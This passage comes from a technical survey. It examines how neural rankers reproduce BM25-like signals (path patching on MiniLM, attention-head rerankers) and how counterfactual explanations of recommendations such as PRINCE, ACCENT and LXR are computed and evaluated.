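Here f_i is the number of times the query word q_i occurs in document d, |d| is the document's length, and L is the average document length in the collection. An engineer sets the constants k and b.

The count f_i is the term frequency. A page that mentions Quebec three times is more likely to be about Quebec than a page that mentions it once, but each further mention adds less. With k = 1.2 and a document of average length, the fraction is 1.00 for one occurrence, 1.38 for two and 1.57 for three, and it never reaches 2.2. This levelling-off is called saturation, and k controls how quickly it happens.

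The constant b controls how strongly the score is corrected for document length, since long documents tend to repeat words more. With b = 0.75, one occurrence in a document of twice the average length counts for 0.71, compared with 1.00 in a document of average length.

IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. A common version is

$$\text{IDF}(q_i)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_i+0.5}{n_i+0.5}\right)$$

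where N is the number of documents and n_i is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, and a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. For the query "population of Quebec", this keeps "of" from deciding the order.

BM25 counts only exact matches, so a page that says "automobile" throughout scores zero for the query "car". Neural rankers can match synonyms, which is why search engines often use BM25 to pick candidates and then a cross-encoder to reorder them.

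### Documents that differ in one property

Researchers in information retrieval have written down what a good ranking formula should do, in rules that they call retrieval axioms. (These are unrelated to the Shapley axioms.) Most of them compare two documents that differ in a single property. Lu and colleagues match the axioms to the parts of BM25 and use them to alter documents:

| Part of BM25 | What the axiom prefers | How the document changes |
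|---|---|---|
| Term frequency | more occurrences of a query word | append "Quebec" to a sentence about Quebec |
| Term frequency, by meaning | words related to the query | append "Toronto" to the same sentence |
| Saturation | a smaller gain from each further occurrence | replace "it" with "Quebec", one sentence at a time |
| Length | less irrelevant text | append sentences on other subjects |
| IDF | rarer query words | no pairs; tested by editing the model |

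Activation patching needs pairs of inputs like these. The retrieval axioms already describe them, whereas in many fields a researcher has to invent the pairs and then argue that they isolate the right property. Lu and colleagues started from 10,000 query-document pairs based on MS MARCO and altered the documents automatically, using GPT-4o for some of the words and sentences. The altered documents can be odd. Few real pages end with a stray "Quebec", for example, so the tests may partly measure how the model handles strange text.

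### Tracing the score backwards

The ranker is a version of MiniLM with 12 layers and about 33 million parameters. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. The input starts with an extra token that doesn't represent a word. The final score depends only on this token's vector, so it can be thought of as a summary token.

Each layer has 12 attention heads. For every token, a head computes weights over all the tokens that add up to 1, then copies information from those tokens in those proportions. After the heads comes an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to the same running vectors, so a head in layer 2 can affect the score directly or through many later components.

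Activation patching measures a head's effect through all those routes at once. Path patching isolates one route, from a sender to a receiver, in four passes:

1. Run the model on the original document and save the activations.
2. Run it on the altered document and save those activations too.
3. Run it on the original document again, but give the sender its activation from the second pass. Hold everything else at its original value except the receiver, and save what the receiver now computes.
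4. Run it on the original document with the receiver's new activation in place, and measure how much the score changes.

Lu and colleagues first took the final score as the receiver and tried each head as the sender. They then made the important heads the receivers and repeated the search, working back towards the input. They ran this search on the two kinds of term-frequency pairs and found three groups of heads.

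In thirteen matching heads, in layers 0 to 8, query tokens attend strongly to identical tokens in the document and mildly to related ones. The attention weights correlate at 0.50 with the similarity of the tokens' embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network, compared with 0.13 in other heads. Adding up the attention from a query word to the whole document gives a soft version of term frequency. In most of these heads, this sum also saturates, meaning that the first occurrence of a word raises it sharply and later occurrences raise it only a little.

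The evidence on length is weaker. Adding irrelevant sentences raises attention in the matching heads, even though it lowers the model's score. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to separate the two signals, but they don't trace how.

Two contextual query representation heads, in layers 8 and 9, spread information from the one or two rarest query words to the rest of the query. Four relevance scoring heads, all in layer 10, then move information from the query tokens to the summary token. In three of them, the summary token attends more to rarer words, and attention correlates with IDF at 0.78 to 0.88. The fourth mainly covers common words. The hypothesis is that these heads are weighted differently in the final score, so that a match on a rare word adds more, as in BM25.

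An exact match seems to raise a document's score much more than a related word does. Documents with an added query word scored 5.1 on average, while those with an added related word scored −2.0. Each head's importance for exact matches correlates almost perfectly (0.9996) with its importance for related words, which Lu and colleagues take to suggest that the model treats the two similarly. But the correlation compares the heads with one another and does not measure how much each kind of match affects the score.

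Replacing the output of each matching head with its average lowered the score of documents with an added query word from 5.1 to −4.4, and that of documents with an added related word from −2.0 to −4.6. The model evidently needs these heads to register a match. However, any ranker that matches words would need such heads, whether or not it computes BM25, and the preprint does not compare this result with removing thirteen other heads.

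### A direction for rare words

Lu and colleagues found that the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, contains information about how rare each token is. They used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple components in order of strength. The strongest component gives each token a single number, which has a correlation of −0.71 with the token's IDF in MS MARCO.

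A probe would show only a correlation like this one, but Lu and colleagues also edited the numbers. For the query "computer science department number", they wrote one document that just repeats "computer" and another that repeats "science". Changing the entry for "computer" toward a higher IDF raised the first document's score, and changing it toward a lower IDF reduced the score. Both effects grew with the size of the edit over most of the range.

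So the component affects how much a word counts, at least in documents made of one repeated word. The edit also changes the word's embedding, which the matching heads use as input, so some of the effect may come from altered matching rather than IDF.

### Rebuilding the score

If the model combines these parts as BM25 does, a simple formula should be able to reproduce its scores. For each query word, let u_i be its number from the embedding component, with the sign reversed so that rare words get high values. Let m_i be a weighted sum of the attention it pays to the document in the thirteen matching heads. Lu and colleagues used linear regression to fit a score of the form

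$$\hat{s}=\sum_i\bigl(\alpha_i\,u_i+\beta_i\,m_i+\gamma_i\,u_i m_i\bigr)$$

The product u_i m_i corresponds to IDF times term frequency. For MS MARCO queries of up to five tokens, the rebuilt scores correlated at 0.82 with the cross-encoder's scores on held-out data, compared with 0.42 for BM25. On 12 further datasets, the median correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25.

These comparisons give the reconstruction an advantage over BM25. BM25 has two adjustable constants and uses only word counts. The regression has many more coefficients, fitted to the cross-encoder's scores, and its inputs come from inside the cross-encoder. It might do well even if the model combined those inputs quite differently from BM25. Lu and colleagues also fitted new regressions for the further datasets, one for each query length, so the 0.84 doesn't show that a single formula works on new data. The preprint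 also doesn't report how the regression does without the product term, which would help to show whether the model multiplies IDF by term frequency or only adds the two.

The results on ranking quality are less favourable. NDCG@10 is NDCG for the first ten places:

| Ranker | Mean NDCG@10 | Median rank correlation with the cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 0.510 | |
| Reconstruction | 0.451 | 0.76 |
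| BM25 | 0.527 | 0.46 |
| Regression on random features | 0.350 | 0.00 |

Lu and colleagues report that the reconstruction keeps 88.4% of the cross-encoder's NDCG@10. But random features keep 69%, so the reconstruction closes only about 63% of the gap between random features and the cross-encoder. BM25 beats both the reconstruction and the cross-encoder, which is unusual because a cross-encoder is meant to improve on BM25's order. The set-up may explain this, since each query had only ten candidates, all selected by BM25, and even a random order gets a respectable score with so few.

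Rank correlation is the better test of faithfulness, and on that measure the reconstruction is clearly closer to the cross-encoder than BM25 is. However, its correlation of 0.84 with the cross-encoder still leaves about 30% of the variance in the scores unexplained.

Some of the rest may come from the MLP layers. Lu and colleagues left these for future work, apart from noting that they had little influence on three of the matching heads. The model may also use knowledge about the world from its earlier training on general text. Lu and colleagues accept that it could implement another word-matching formula, such as TF-IDF, which uses similar signals. Their experiments give good evidence that MiniLM matches words and gives rare ones more weight, but much less evidence that it combines these signals the way BM25 does.

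### The same ranker beside two others

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, studied the same MiniLM ranker alongside 12-layer and 24-layer versions of MonoBERT. They used web queries like those the rankers had trained on, and six other collections that include medical, financial and news texts.

They estimated each head's importance from gradients, following how the output changes as a blank input gradually turns into the real one. Eight of the ten most important heads in MiniLM are among Lu and colleagues' thirteen matching heads. The two studies used very different methods, so this overlap is fairly strong confirmation that those heads matter. MiniLM's most important components were also much the same in every collection, while those of the two MonoBERT models varied more.

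All three models go through similar stages. Query and document tokens exchange information for most of the layers, then the query tokens accumulate the result, and the summary token collects it near the end. MiniLM moves the information into the summary token within one to three layers, mostly from the query tokens, which fits what Lu and colleagues found in layer 10. The larger MonoBERT takes more layers to do this and continues to process the information in the summary token, so a formula that approximates MiniLM might not approximate MonoBERT well.

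The two studies agree less on words that are related but not identical. Vast and colleagues find that heads for identical tokens tend to be in early layers and heads for related tokens in later ones. One of their related-token heads, head 2 of layer 9, isn't among the thirteen matching heads. Lu and colleagues appended single related words without any context, so they may have missed heads that depend on the surrounding sentence.

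An earlier paper by the same group suggests how a head can detect matches at all. In *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2025), they split a query token's vector into a part q that all query tokens share and a part x for the word itself, and a document token's vector into d and y in the same way. If A is the matrix that a head uses to compare tokens, the strength of attention before normalisation is roughly

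$$q^{\top}A\,d+x^{\top}A\,y$$

The first term sets how much the head favours attention from query to document, regardless of the words. The second is large when the two words are alike. The MonoBERT heads that attended most differently to relevant and irrelevant documents tended to have both a preference for attention between query and document and a matrix that pairs similar vectors.

### Evidence against relevance

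BM25 gives a document zero if it contains none of the query words, and each match adds to the score. MiniLM may instead start with a high score and subtract from it. Vast and colleagues gave the three models a query and an unrelated document, which all three scored close to zero. They then blocked all attention except from the summary token to itself and raised the weight of that connection from 0 to 1. In MiniLM, the predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight (correlation 0.92). Neither MonoBERT model showed a steady rise. Another MiniLM, trained with irrelevant documents that were harder to tell from relevant ones, predicted "relevant" at every weight.

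Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM's score may be high by default and fall when the model finds signs that the document doesn't fit the query. In support of this, some of its heads show more attention between query and document when the document is irrelevant. But the experiment used one query and one document, and blocking nearly all attention puts the network in a state that never occurred in training.

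The result is compatible with the reconstruction, because a formula can predict MiniLM's scores well without describing how the network computes them. Suppose a document contains two of the three words in a query. A ranker could give it one point for each match, or start at three points and subtract one for the missing word. These are different mechanisms, but they give every document the same score, so a regression on the scores couldn't distinguish them.

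### Rankers that encode query and document separately

A bi-encoder turns the query into one vector and the document into another, and typically takes their inner product as the score. It is faster than a cross-encoder because a search engine can compute the document vectors in advance. But query tokens never attend to document tokens, so a bi-encoder can't have heads that match words across the two texts.

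The paired documents still work. *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package that applies activation patching to both kinds of ranker. The package pads the original document so that both inputs have the same number of tokens, then copies activations from the run with the higher expected score into the other run.

In a demonstration, Parry and colleagues added either a random query word or the rarest one to 1,000 texts. Several heads of the cross-encoder responded consistently, mostly in the final layers. In the bi-encoder, the response was spread across many heads, and rare words affected different late heads from other query words. Bi-encoders do have some specialised heads, since earlier work on one called TAS-B found heads that encode term frequency. But Parry and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary, and the package didn't yet support path patching,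 so the demonstration doesn't show whether a bi-encoder has a chain of heads like MiniLM's.

### Attention heads as rankers

General-purpose language models can also rerank documents. One method puts all the candidates into a single prompt, followed by the query, and measures how much attention the query tokens pay to each candidate. For a head h, the score of document d is

$$s_h(d)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\sum_{j\in d}a^h_{tj}$$

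where a^h_{tj} is the attention from query token t to document token j. This is close to the quantity that Lu and colleagues add up in MiniLM's matching heads. Here, though, it directly determines the order.

Most heads in a language model do other work, so the choice of heads matters. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) pick the heads that pay the most attention to relevant documents in a small labelled sample. To reduce bias, they subtract the attention each document gets when the query is just "N/A". With 16 heads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they reached an average NDCG@10 of 49.7 (out of 100) on 11 datasets, against 48.5 for a similar method that uses all the heads and 38.4 for BM25. With the 70-billion-parameter version, their method scored 50.1, lower than the 51.9 from asking the model to write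 out the order. When they disabled 32 heads chosen this way in the smaller model, it almost completely lost the ability to find a fact hidden in a long text.

A head that pays a lot of attention to the relevant document may pay just as much to the wrong ones. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each head by

$$\frac{e^{s_h(d^+)/t}}{e^{s_h(d^+)/t}+\sum_i e^{s_h(d_i^-)/t}}$$

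where d⁺ is the relevant document, the d_i⁻ are similar but irrelevant ones, and t controls how sharply the formula separates them. The difference is largest on Quora, a dataset where the task is to find duplicate questions. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all the heads together scored 71.3, eight heads chosen by Zhang and colleagues' criterion scored 61.0, and eight chosen by the new one scored 81.2. The order before reranking scored 86.7, however, so all three made it worse.

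The best heads were mostly in the middle layers. Tran and colleagues could remove the second half of the layers with almost no loss of accuracy, because their method takes its scores from the attention weights and doesn't use the model's final output. This shows where the heads useful for ranking are, but not necessarily where the same model would compute an order if asked to write one out.

In *RE3RANK*, Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) instead use attention from generated reasoning. One model writes reasoning about the question and the candidates, and two heads of a second model score each candidate by the attention it gets from that reasoning. The researchers train both models together for ranking. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 82.2 NDCG@10 on nine benchmarks, 3.1 points above the strongest earlier reranker they tested.

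Attention weights determine the order in these rerankers, so an explanation that reports them is faithful to the last step of the computation, but it doesn't explain why the heads attend to one document more than another. Vast and colleagues cite a probing study of language models fine-tuned for ranking. The study found that the models' activations encode how many query words a document contains, but it found no linear encoding of the document's BM25 score.

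## Explaining a recommendation by the user's own actions

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that explains a recommendation by the smallest set of the user's own actions whose removal would change it. In the paper's example, an online shop recommends a backpack to Alice, who has bought hiking shoes, reviewed a camera and rated a travel power bank. Without those three actions, the shop would have recommended an iPad. This is a counterfactual explanation in which the only change allowed is deleting past actions.

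Many earlier methods explained recommendations with a path through other people. Alice might learn that she was recommended the backpack because she follows Bob, who bought a tent, which is in the same category as the backpack. Bob may not want her to know what he bought. Hiding his name doesn't help much if Alice follows only a few people and can guess it. Leaving out every path that contains another person would protect Bob, but the explanation would be unfaithful whenever the recommendation depended on him. Alice also can't change what Bob bought, whereas she can delete her own camera review.

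Other customers still affect what Alice sees, just as strangers affected Ana's beekeeping documentary. PRINCE keeps their behaviour fixed and varies only Alice's.

### Random walks from the customer

PRINCE explains recommenders that use Personalized PageRank. The shop's data form a graph, with nodes for users, items, reviews and categories, and edges for actions such as rating an item. An imaginary surfer starts at Alice's node. At each step, it jumps back to her node with probability α (0.15 in the experiments) and otherwise follows a random edge out of the current node. An item's score, PPR(u, i), is the long-run share of time that a surfer returning to user u spends at item i. The shop recommends the highest-scoring item that Alice has no edge to.

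The surfer can only leave Alice through one of her actions, so an item's score is a weighted sum over them:

$$PPR(u,i)=(1-\alpha)\sum_{n}W(u,n)\,PPR(n,i)$$

Here n ranges over the nodes that Alice's actions lead to, and W(u, n) is the probability of leaving her node towards n.

Removing the actions with the largest terms may not help push the backpack out of first place, because those actions may support the iPad just as much. The terms also change with every removal, because a surfer who starts at the camera may pass through Alice's node again and leave through another of her actions.

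Ghazimatin and colleagues get around both problems by first deleting all of Alice's actions. Let P(n, i) be the score of item i for a surfer who starts at n in this reduced graph. These values don't depend on which actions Alice eventually keeps. If she keeps the set K, the backpack b outranks a replacement r exactly when

$$\sum_{n\in K}W(u,n)\,\bigl[P(n,b)-P(n,r)\bigr]>0$$

K affects how often the surfer returns to Alice, but this multiplies both items' scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change which item scores higher.

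Each term in the sum is now a fixed number, the contribution of one action to the backpack's lead. PRINCE removes actions one at a time, starting with the largest contribution, until the sum falls below zero. No other set of the same size would lower the sum further, so the first set that works is as small as possible.

The paper illustrates this with a toy graph, where user n1 has edges to n2 and n3, and the candidate items are n4 and n5. At first, n4 scores 0.160 and n5 scores 0.085. The edge to n2 contributes 0.095 to n4's lead and the edge to n3 contributes −0.022, for a total of 0.073. Removing the edge to n2 leaves −0.022, so n5 should now score higher. The recomputed scores are 0.078 for n4 and 0.110 for n5. Deleting the edge raises n5's score because the surfer now always leaves n1 through n3.

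A customer's 30 actions have more than a billion subsets, but PRINCE only has to sort 30 numbers for each candidate replacement and keep the smallest set it finds. With |I| candidates and |A| actions, this takes on the order of |I| × |A| × log |A| steps, plus the time to compute the PageRank scores, which is also polynomial.

The proof requires that the deletions affect only edges leaving Alice. In the experiments, edges for ratings and reviews run in both directions, so deleting the edge from Alice to the camera leaves the edge from the camera back to Alice. The explanation "If you had not reviewed the camera" therefore describes a graph that still contains one of the review's two edges.

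### Amazon and Goodreads

Ghazimatin and colleagues tested PRINCE on data from Amazon and the book review site Goodreads, with 500 users who had 10 to 100 actions each. They compared it with two simpler methods. One removes the actions that contribute most to the recommended item's own score, and the other repeatedly removes the first edge on the shortest path to the item. The table shows the average number of actions in an explanation when the replacement had to come from the original top k items.

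| Data | Method | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | PRINCE | 5.09 | 3.41 | 2.66 | 1.80 |
| Amazon | Highest contributions | 6.87 | 4.62 | 3.66 | 2.39 |
| Amazon | Shortest paths | 7.57 | 5.01 | 4.15 | 3.28 |
| Goodreads | PRINCE | 2.05 | 1.66 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Goodreads | Highest contributions | 2.86 | 2.19 | 1.45 | 1.12 |
| Goodreads | Shortest paths | 5.38 | 4.37 | 3.28 | 2.90 |

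PRINCE finds the smallest set of actions by construction, so the experiment only measures how much longer the simpler methods' explanations are. On Amazon the difference is about one action. On Goodreads, with ten or more candidates, removing the actions with the highest contributions gives explanations that are practically as short.

In one Amazon case, PRINCE explains the recommendation of a baby stroller by a single action, a high rating for a nursery storage cubby. Removing the actions with the highest contributions instead takes five actions, starting with one involving a men's hair paste. Without the cubby rating, the recommender would have suggested a Google Chromecast, a device for streaming video to a television. That claim is correct for this recommender, but it may not help a parent understand why the stroller was recommended.

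In a survey of 500 crowd workers, 70% found explanations based on the user's own actions more useful than paths, and about 75% had privacy concerns about appearing in other people's explanations. However, the survey described explanations based on the user's own actions as letting users control their recommendations, which may have swayed the answers. In a separate study, workers rated explanations from 1 to 3, and PRINCE averaged 1.91, compared with 1.78 for a path-based method. For the 154 of 200 explanations that contained a single action, PRINCE's lead was not statistically significant.

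### Hiding an action or retraining without it

PRINCE's recommender learns very little, since the graph of actions is most of the model. Deleting an action changes the data and the model together. With a neural recommender, as with Ana's gardening programmes, one can either hide the actions from the trained model or retrain it without them. Write x for a user's history, S for the films in question and θ for the learned parameters. The output is then either

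$$f_{\theta}(x\setminus S)\quad\text{or}\quad f_{\theta^{-S}}(x\setminus S)$$

where θ^{−S} are the parameters one would get by training again on data without S.

Hiding films from a trained recommender shows what it would recommend if the user deleted them from their history. Finding out what it would have recommended if the user had never watched them requires retraining it without them. Some recommenders store a fixed vector for each user and don't read the history when they make a recommendation, so hiding a film changes nothing until someone recomputes the vector.

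The two answers will probably be close when a user's actions are a tiny part of the data. They can differ more for an obscure film with five viewers, where one person's viewing is a fifth of the model's data on the film's audience.

Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, address the retraining question with a method called ACCENT. Retraining for every possible set of actions would be far too slow, so ACCENT estimates the result with influence functions. For one training interaction z out of n,

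$$\theta^{-z}-\theta\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The gradient ∇L describes how the loss on z changes with the parameters. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average loss over all the data, which describe how sharply that loss curves around the current parameters. Together, ∇L and H predict where the parameters would settle without z.

For each of the user's actions, ACCENT puts the parameters predicted without that action into the model and calculates how much the gap in score between the recommended film and a replacement would shrink. It adds up these reductions, largest first, until they exceed the gap. In the paper's example, a user would have got *Apt Pupil* instead of *The Godfather II* if she had not watched *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather*.

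Tran and colleagues checked these claims by retraining the models. They used 452 users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and two neural recommenders, NCF and RCF. When replacements came from the top five recommendations, the predicted replacement happened for 82% of users with RCF but only 57% with NCF. For NCF, the typical error in the estimated influence of a set (0.36) was about as large as the spread of the true influences (0.34). To save computation, ACCENT assumes that removing an action changes only the vectors for that user and item, which seems to be too crude for NCF.

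The experiment also gives a rough idea of how often hiding and retraining disagree. One baseline hides films in order of their attention weights, without retraining the RCF model, until the model's output changes. When the model was retrained without those films, the expected replacement happened for only 73% of users. Some failures may be users for whom no set of films worked even when hidden. Chance differences between training runs could explain others, although Tran and colleagues turned off dropout, one source of randomness, to limit them.

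Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, use retraining to score explanations that other methods have produced. They remove the explaining actions S, retrain, and compare the recommended item i with its strongest competitor:

$$\max_{j\neq i}f(u,j;\theta^{-S})-f(u,i;\theta^{-S})$$

The result is positive if item i is no longer ranked first. The competitors j include the removed items, since a system can recommend a film that the user has not watched. Including them makes this more realistic than the *Godfather II* example. Without *The Godfather* in her history, the user might well have been recommended that film, but ACCENT chooses replacements only from the original list.

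Yao and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation because it keeps the item vectors fixed and updates only the user vectors. They asked 400 people to rate explanations of film recommendations. People's ratings of how well an explanation helped them understand the recommendation had a correlation of 0.44 with the full score, 0.42 with the reduced version, and 0.36 with simple overlap between film genres. The survey contained only 12 explanations, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Agreement with people's ratings is also evidence that an explanation is convincing, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from faithfulness.

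### Learned masks and paths between users

Two other methods deal with the hiding question. One of them, LXR, trains a second neural network to explain the recommender. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) describes how this network takes a user's history and a recommended item, and returns a mask with a number from 0 to 1 for each past action. The recommender's parameters stay frozen during training. With a good mask, the item's score stays high when only the marked actions remain, and falls when they are hidden. A penalty on the size of the mask keeps the explanation short. Training takes a lot of computation, but each new explanation then takes only a few milliseconds.

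SPINRec, from Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, uses gradients instead. It gradually turns another user's history z into Alice's history x and adds up the effect of each item along the way:

$$m_i=(x_i-z_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(z+t(x-z)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The attributions m_i add up to the difference between the two users' scores for the recommended item. Methods of this kind usually start from an empty history. An item that Alice never touched is then 0 at both ends of the path, so its attribution is always 0, even if its absence affects the recommendation. SPINRec therefore samples the histories of about ten real users, makes one explanation from each, and keeps the one that does best on a fidelity metric.

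### Tests that hide actions

Fidelity metrics in this field test an explanation by removing actions from the user's history and checking how the recommendation changes. The most common one, POS@K, removes actions step by step, starting with those rated highest in the explanation, and records the share of steps at which the recommended item is still in the top K. A low value means that the recommendation depended on the highest-rated actions. NEG@K starts with the lowest-rated actions, so a high value is better. Other metrics track the item's score or rank.

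Barkan and colleagues report these values of POS@5 for MovieLens with three recommenders, a matrix factorization model (MF), a variational autoencoder (VAE) and NCF:

| Method | MF | VAE | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the recommended item | 0.646 | 0.412 | 0.263 |
| ACCENT | 0.707 | 0.483 | 0.306 |
| FIA | 0.432 | 0.234 | 0.215 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 |
| Path from an empty history | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
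| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 |

ACCENT does worse than picking the most similar films. It was built to predict the effect of retraining, whereas this test hides actions from a fixed model. That difference can't fully explain the result, because FIA, the influence method ACCENT extends, does well. ACCENT also searches for actions that favour the recommended film over one particular rival, but the film must fall behind at least five others to leave the top five.

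SPINRec leads in every column. However, it generates several explanations and selects one using a metric from the same family as the tests, while most of the other methods produce only one. Barkan and colleagues attribute its lead over the path that starts from an empty history to its use of absent items, but some of that lead may come from this selection.

In a 2025 paper, a team that included everyone who developed SPINRec criticised metrics of this kind for hiding a fixed percentage of each history, which doesn't control how long an explanation is, and for mixing actions that support a recommendation with actions that count against it. Barkan and colleagues therefore also used that paper's refined test, which hides a fixed number of actions. After the test hides the four films that SPINRec ranks as most important to a recommendation, the recommended film is still in the top five for 91%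 of MovieLens users with MF, 69% with the VAE and 64% with NCF. A three- or four-film explanation like the examples in these papers would therefore often be false for these users. On a dataset of music ratings from Yahoo, the recommended item stays in the top five for 46% of users with MF.

### Eleven explainers on the same data

Each of these methods did well in its own paper. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), presented at the information retrieval conference SIGIR, tested eleven explainers under one protocol. Six were made for recommenders, and five came from research on graph neural networks. They were tested on six recommenders, including MF, a VAE, the diffusion model DiffRec and the graph network LightGCN, with data from MovieLens, Yahoo and a small set of Amazon fashion purchases. Model parameters stayed fixed, so all the results concern hiding actions from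 a trained model.

Most earlier evaluations covered only one recommended item, usually the top one, although users typically see a list. A 2025 conference paper by Mohammadi and colleagues had already called for evaluation beyond the top item. Nguyen and colleagues test explanations at two levels. An item-level explanation has to push one chosen item out of the top K, while a list-level explanation has to push out as many of the K items as possible with a single set of changes.

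For explainers that return a set of changes, the main metric is the share of target items that leave the top K. At the list level, a second metric gives more weight to changes near the top:

$$1-\frac{\sum_{k:\,r_k\le K}1/\log_2(r_k+1)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}1/\log_2(k+1)}$$

Here r_k is the new rank of the item originally in place k. The discount is the one used in NDCG. The next table gives item-level results for the top five, with the average number of changes in brackets.

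| Explainer | Recommender | Amazon | MovieLens | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | MF | 26% (0.5) | 11% (9.0) | 19% (4.5) |
| ACCENT | MF | 19% (0.5) | 15% (1.0) | 23% (0.9) |
| LXR | MF | 70% (1.9) | 76% (10.8) | 65% (2.5) |
| GREASE | LightGCN | 84% (9.3) | 12% (34) | 20% (25) |
| UNR-Explainer | LightGCN | 48% (2.1) | 13% (1.2) | 21% (1.7) |
| CF² | LightGCN | 42% (25) | 54% (66,373) | 48% (18,522) |
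| C2Explainer | LightGCN | 52% (111) | 93% (221,161) | out of memory |

PRINCE's guarantee does not carry over to MF because the proof covers only Personalized PageRank. On MF, the method succeeds for at most about a quarter of items. ACCENT's averages of one change or fewer mean that it sometimes removed nothing. Both methods were designed to replace the top item, which requires only one other item to overtake it, so the benchmark's task is harder than the one in their original papers.

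C2Explainer has the best success rate on MovieLens, but it adds or deletes 221,161 interactions on average, in a dataset of about 575,000. A version that can only delete interactions still deletes about 9,000. An explanation this long is unreadable, and nearly all of it would concern other people's behaviour, which raises the same problems as the paths through Bob. Limiting the changes to the paths between user and item didn't help much either, and on Amazon it often worked less well than changing only the user's own interactions.

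LXR's reported advantage partly held up. When explainers rate each action instead of returning a set, LXR has the lowest POS values with MF on all three datasets. It also does well with the VAE, but with DiffRec, LIME-RS, an adaptation of LIME, beats it by a wide margin. In nearly every comparison using MF, LXR's ratings are the most concentrated on a few actions, but turning them into a set with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 produces longer explanations than ACCENT's. GREASE, made for graph recommenders, performs very well on the small Amazon dataset but poorly on the two larger ones.

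Some results on Amazon are weak evidence about any explainer. For LIME-RS with MF, POS@5 is 0.168 and NEG@5 is 0.172, so hiding the supposedly most important actions first has almost the same effect as hiding the least important first. ACCENT's two values are also nearly equal. Amazon users have only about five actions each, so an explainer has little to rank.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the explainers mostly performed similarly at the item and list levels. CLEAR, a graph explainer, was an exception, ranking second on Amazon at the item level but near the bottom at the list level. For LXR on MovieLens, one set of about 19 actions displaces 75% of the top five on average, while a set of about 11 displaces a single item 76% of the time. SPINRec is not among the eleven explainers, so the benchmark doesn't test the claim that it is better than LXR.

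### Why one film ranks above another

Users may also want a pairwise explanation of why one film ranks above another. Varasteh and colleagues adapt LXR to find actions whose removal would reverse the order of two items. Their network makes one mask for the higher item and one for the lower, and multiplies the first by one minus the second. This picks out actions that help the higher item but not the lower. In their example, *Alien* ranks above *Braveheart* because the user's history includes *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*.

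On MovieLens with MF, their best version reversed the pair for 80% of users, compared with 72% for LXR and 68% for ACCENT. It needed 24 films on average, compared with 33 for LXR and 28 for ACCENT. These sets are large partly because the test hides films in steps of 10% of the user's history. MovieLens users have about 95 films on average, so the smallest set the test could find for a typical user has nine or ten.

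Some pairs may be impossible to reverse. Varasteh and colleagues suggest that no realistic change to a user's history would put the Iranian art film *A Taste of Cherry* above *Barbie* in a recommender trained on a general American audience. Popular items also matter as explanations. With MF, barring the 15% most popular items from explanations reduced the share of Yahoo users with a reversible pair from 87% to 24%. However, telling a user that the order would change if they had never seen *Titanic* may be correct but not very useful.

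### Changes that real users might have made

A set of deletions can also leave a history that no real user would have. In *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025) look for small changes that leave a likely history, according to a probability model trained on other users. They call this plausibility, which is different from how convincing an explanation is. They write the recommender and the probability model as one optimisation problem and solve it exactly where possible. For the linear recommender in their tests, the solver proved its solution was the best in more than 90% of cases. This is close to PRINCE's guarantee for a different kind of system.

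Explanations that produce more likely histories have to be longer. On binarised data from Yelp, a business review site, the average explanation grew from 1.7 changes to 2.7 when likelihood was added to the objective, and to 4.2 when the new history had to be at least as likely as the median user's.

Černý and colleagues also compared two criteria for deciding whether a recommendation has changed. One requires the item to fall below a given rank, and the other requires its score to fall below the score of the item at that rank. The second is easier to satisfy, but about 30% of the resulting explanations left the item in the top K because the other items' scores fell too.

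They then showed 20 people explanations of cashback offers based on the people's own card payments. The version with the highest average rating used the score condition and no probability model. It doesn't guarantee that removing the merchants it names would move the offer down the list. It was rated significantly better than the two versions that added a probability model to the same condition, and better than the version that guaranteed a fall in rank and also had no probability model. It also named the fewest merchants, about three on average, and respondents said they preferred short explanations.

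## Finding concepts inside a recommender with sparse autoencoders

Explanations that list a user's own actions can show which films led to a recommendation, but not what the recommender has learned about those films. A recommender trained only on interactions has no access to titles, genres or plots, and the numbers in the vectors it learns have no labels. If a Shapley value showed that coordinate 17 of a film's vector added 0.4 to its score, a reader still would not know what that coordinate represents.

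The coordinates may not even have a fixed meaning. In matrix factorization, applying the same rotation R to every user vector p and item vector q leaves their inner products, and so all the scores, unchanged:

$$(Rp)^{\top}(Rq)=p^{\top}q$$

Rotating the user and item embeddings together changes their coordinates without changing the recommendations. The usual training objectives don't favour any particular rotation, so a concept such as horror could lie along any direction in the space.

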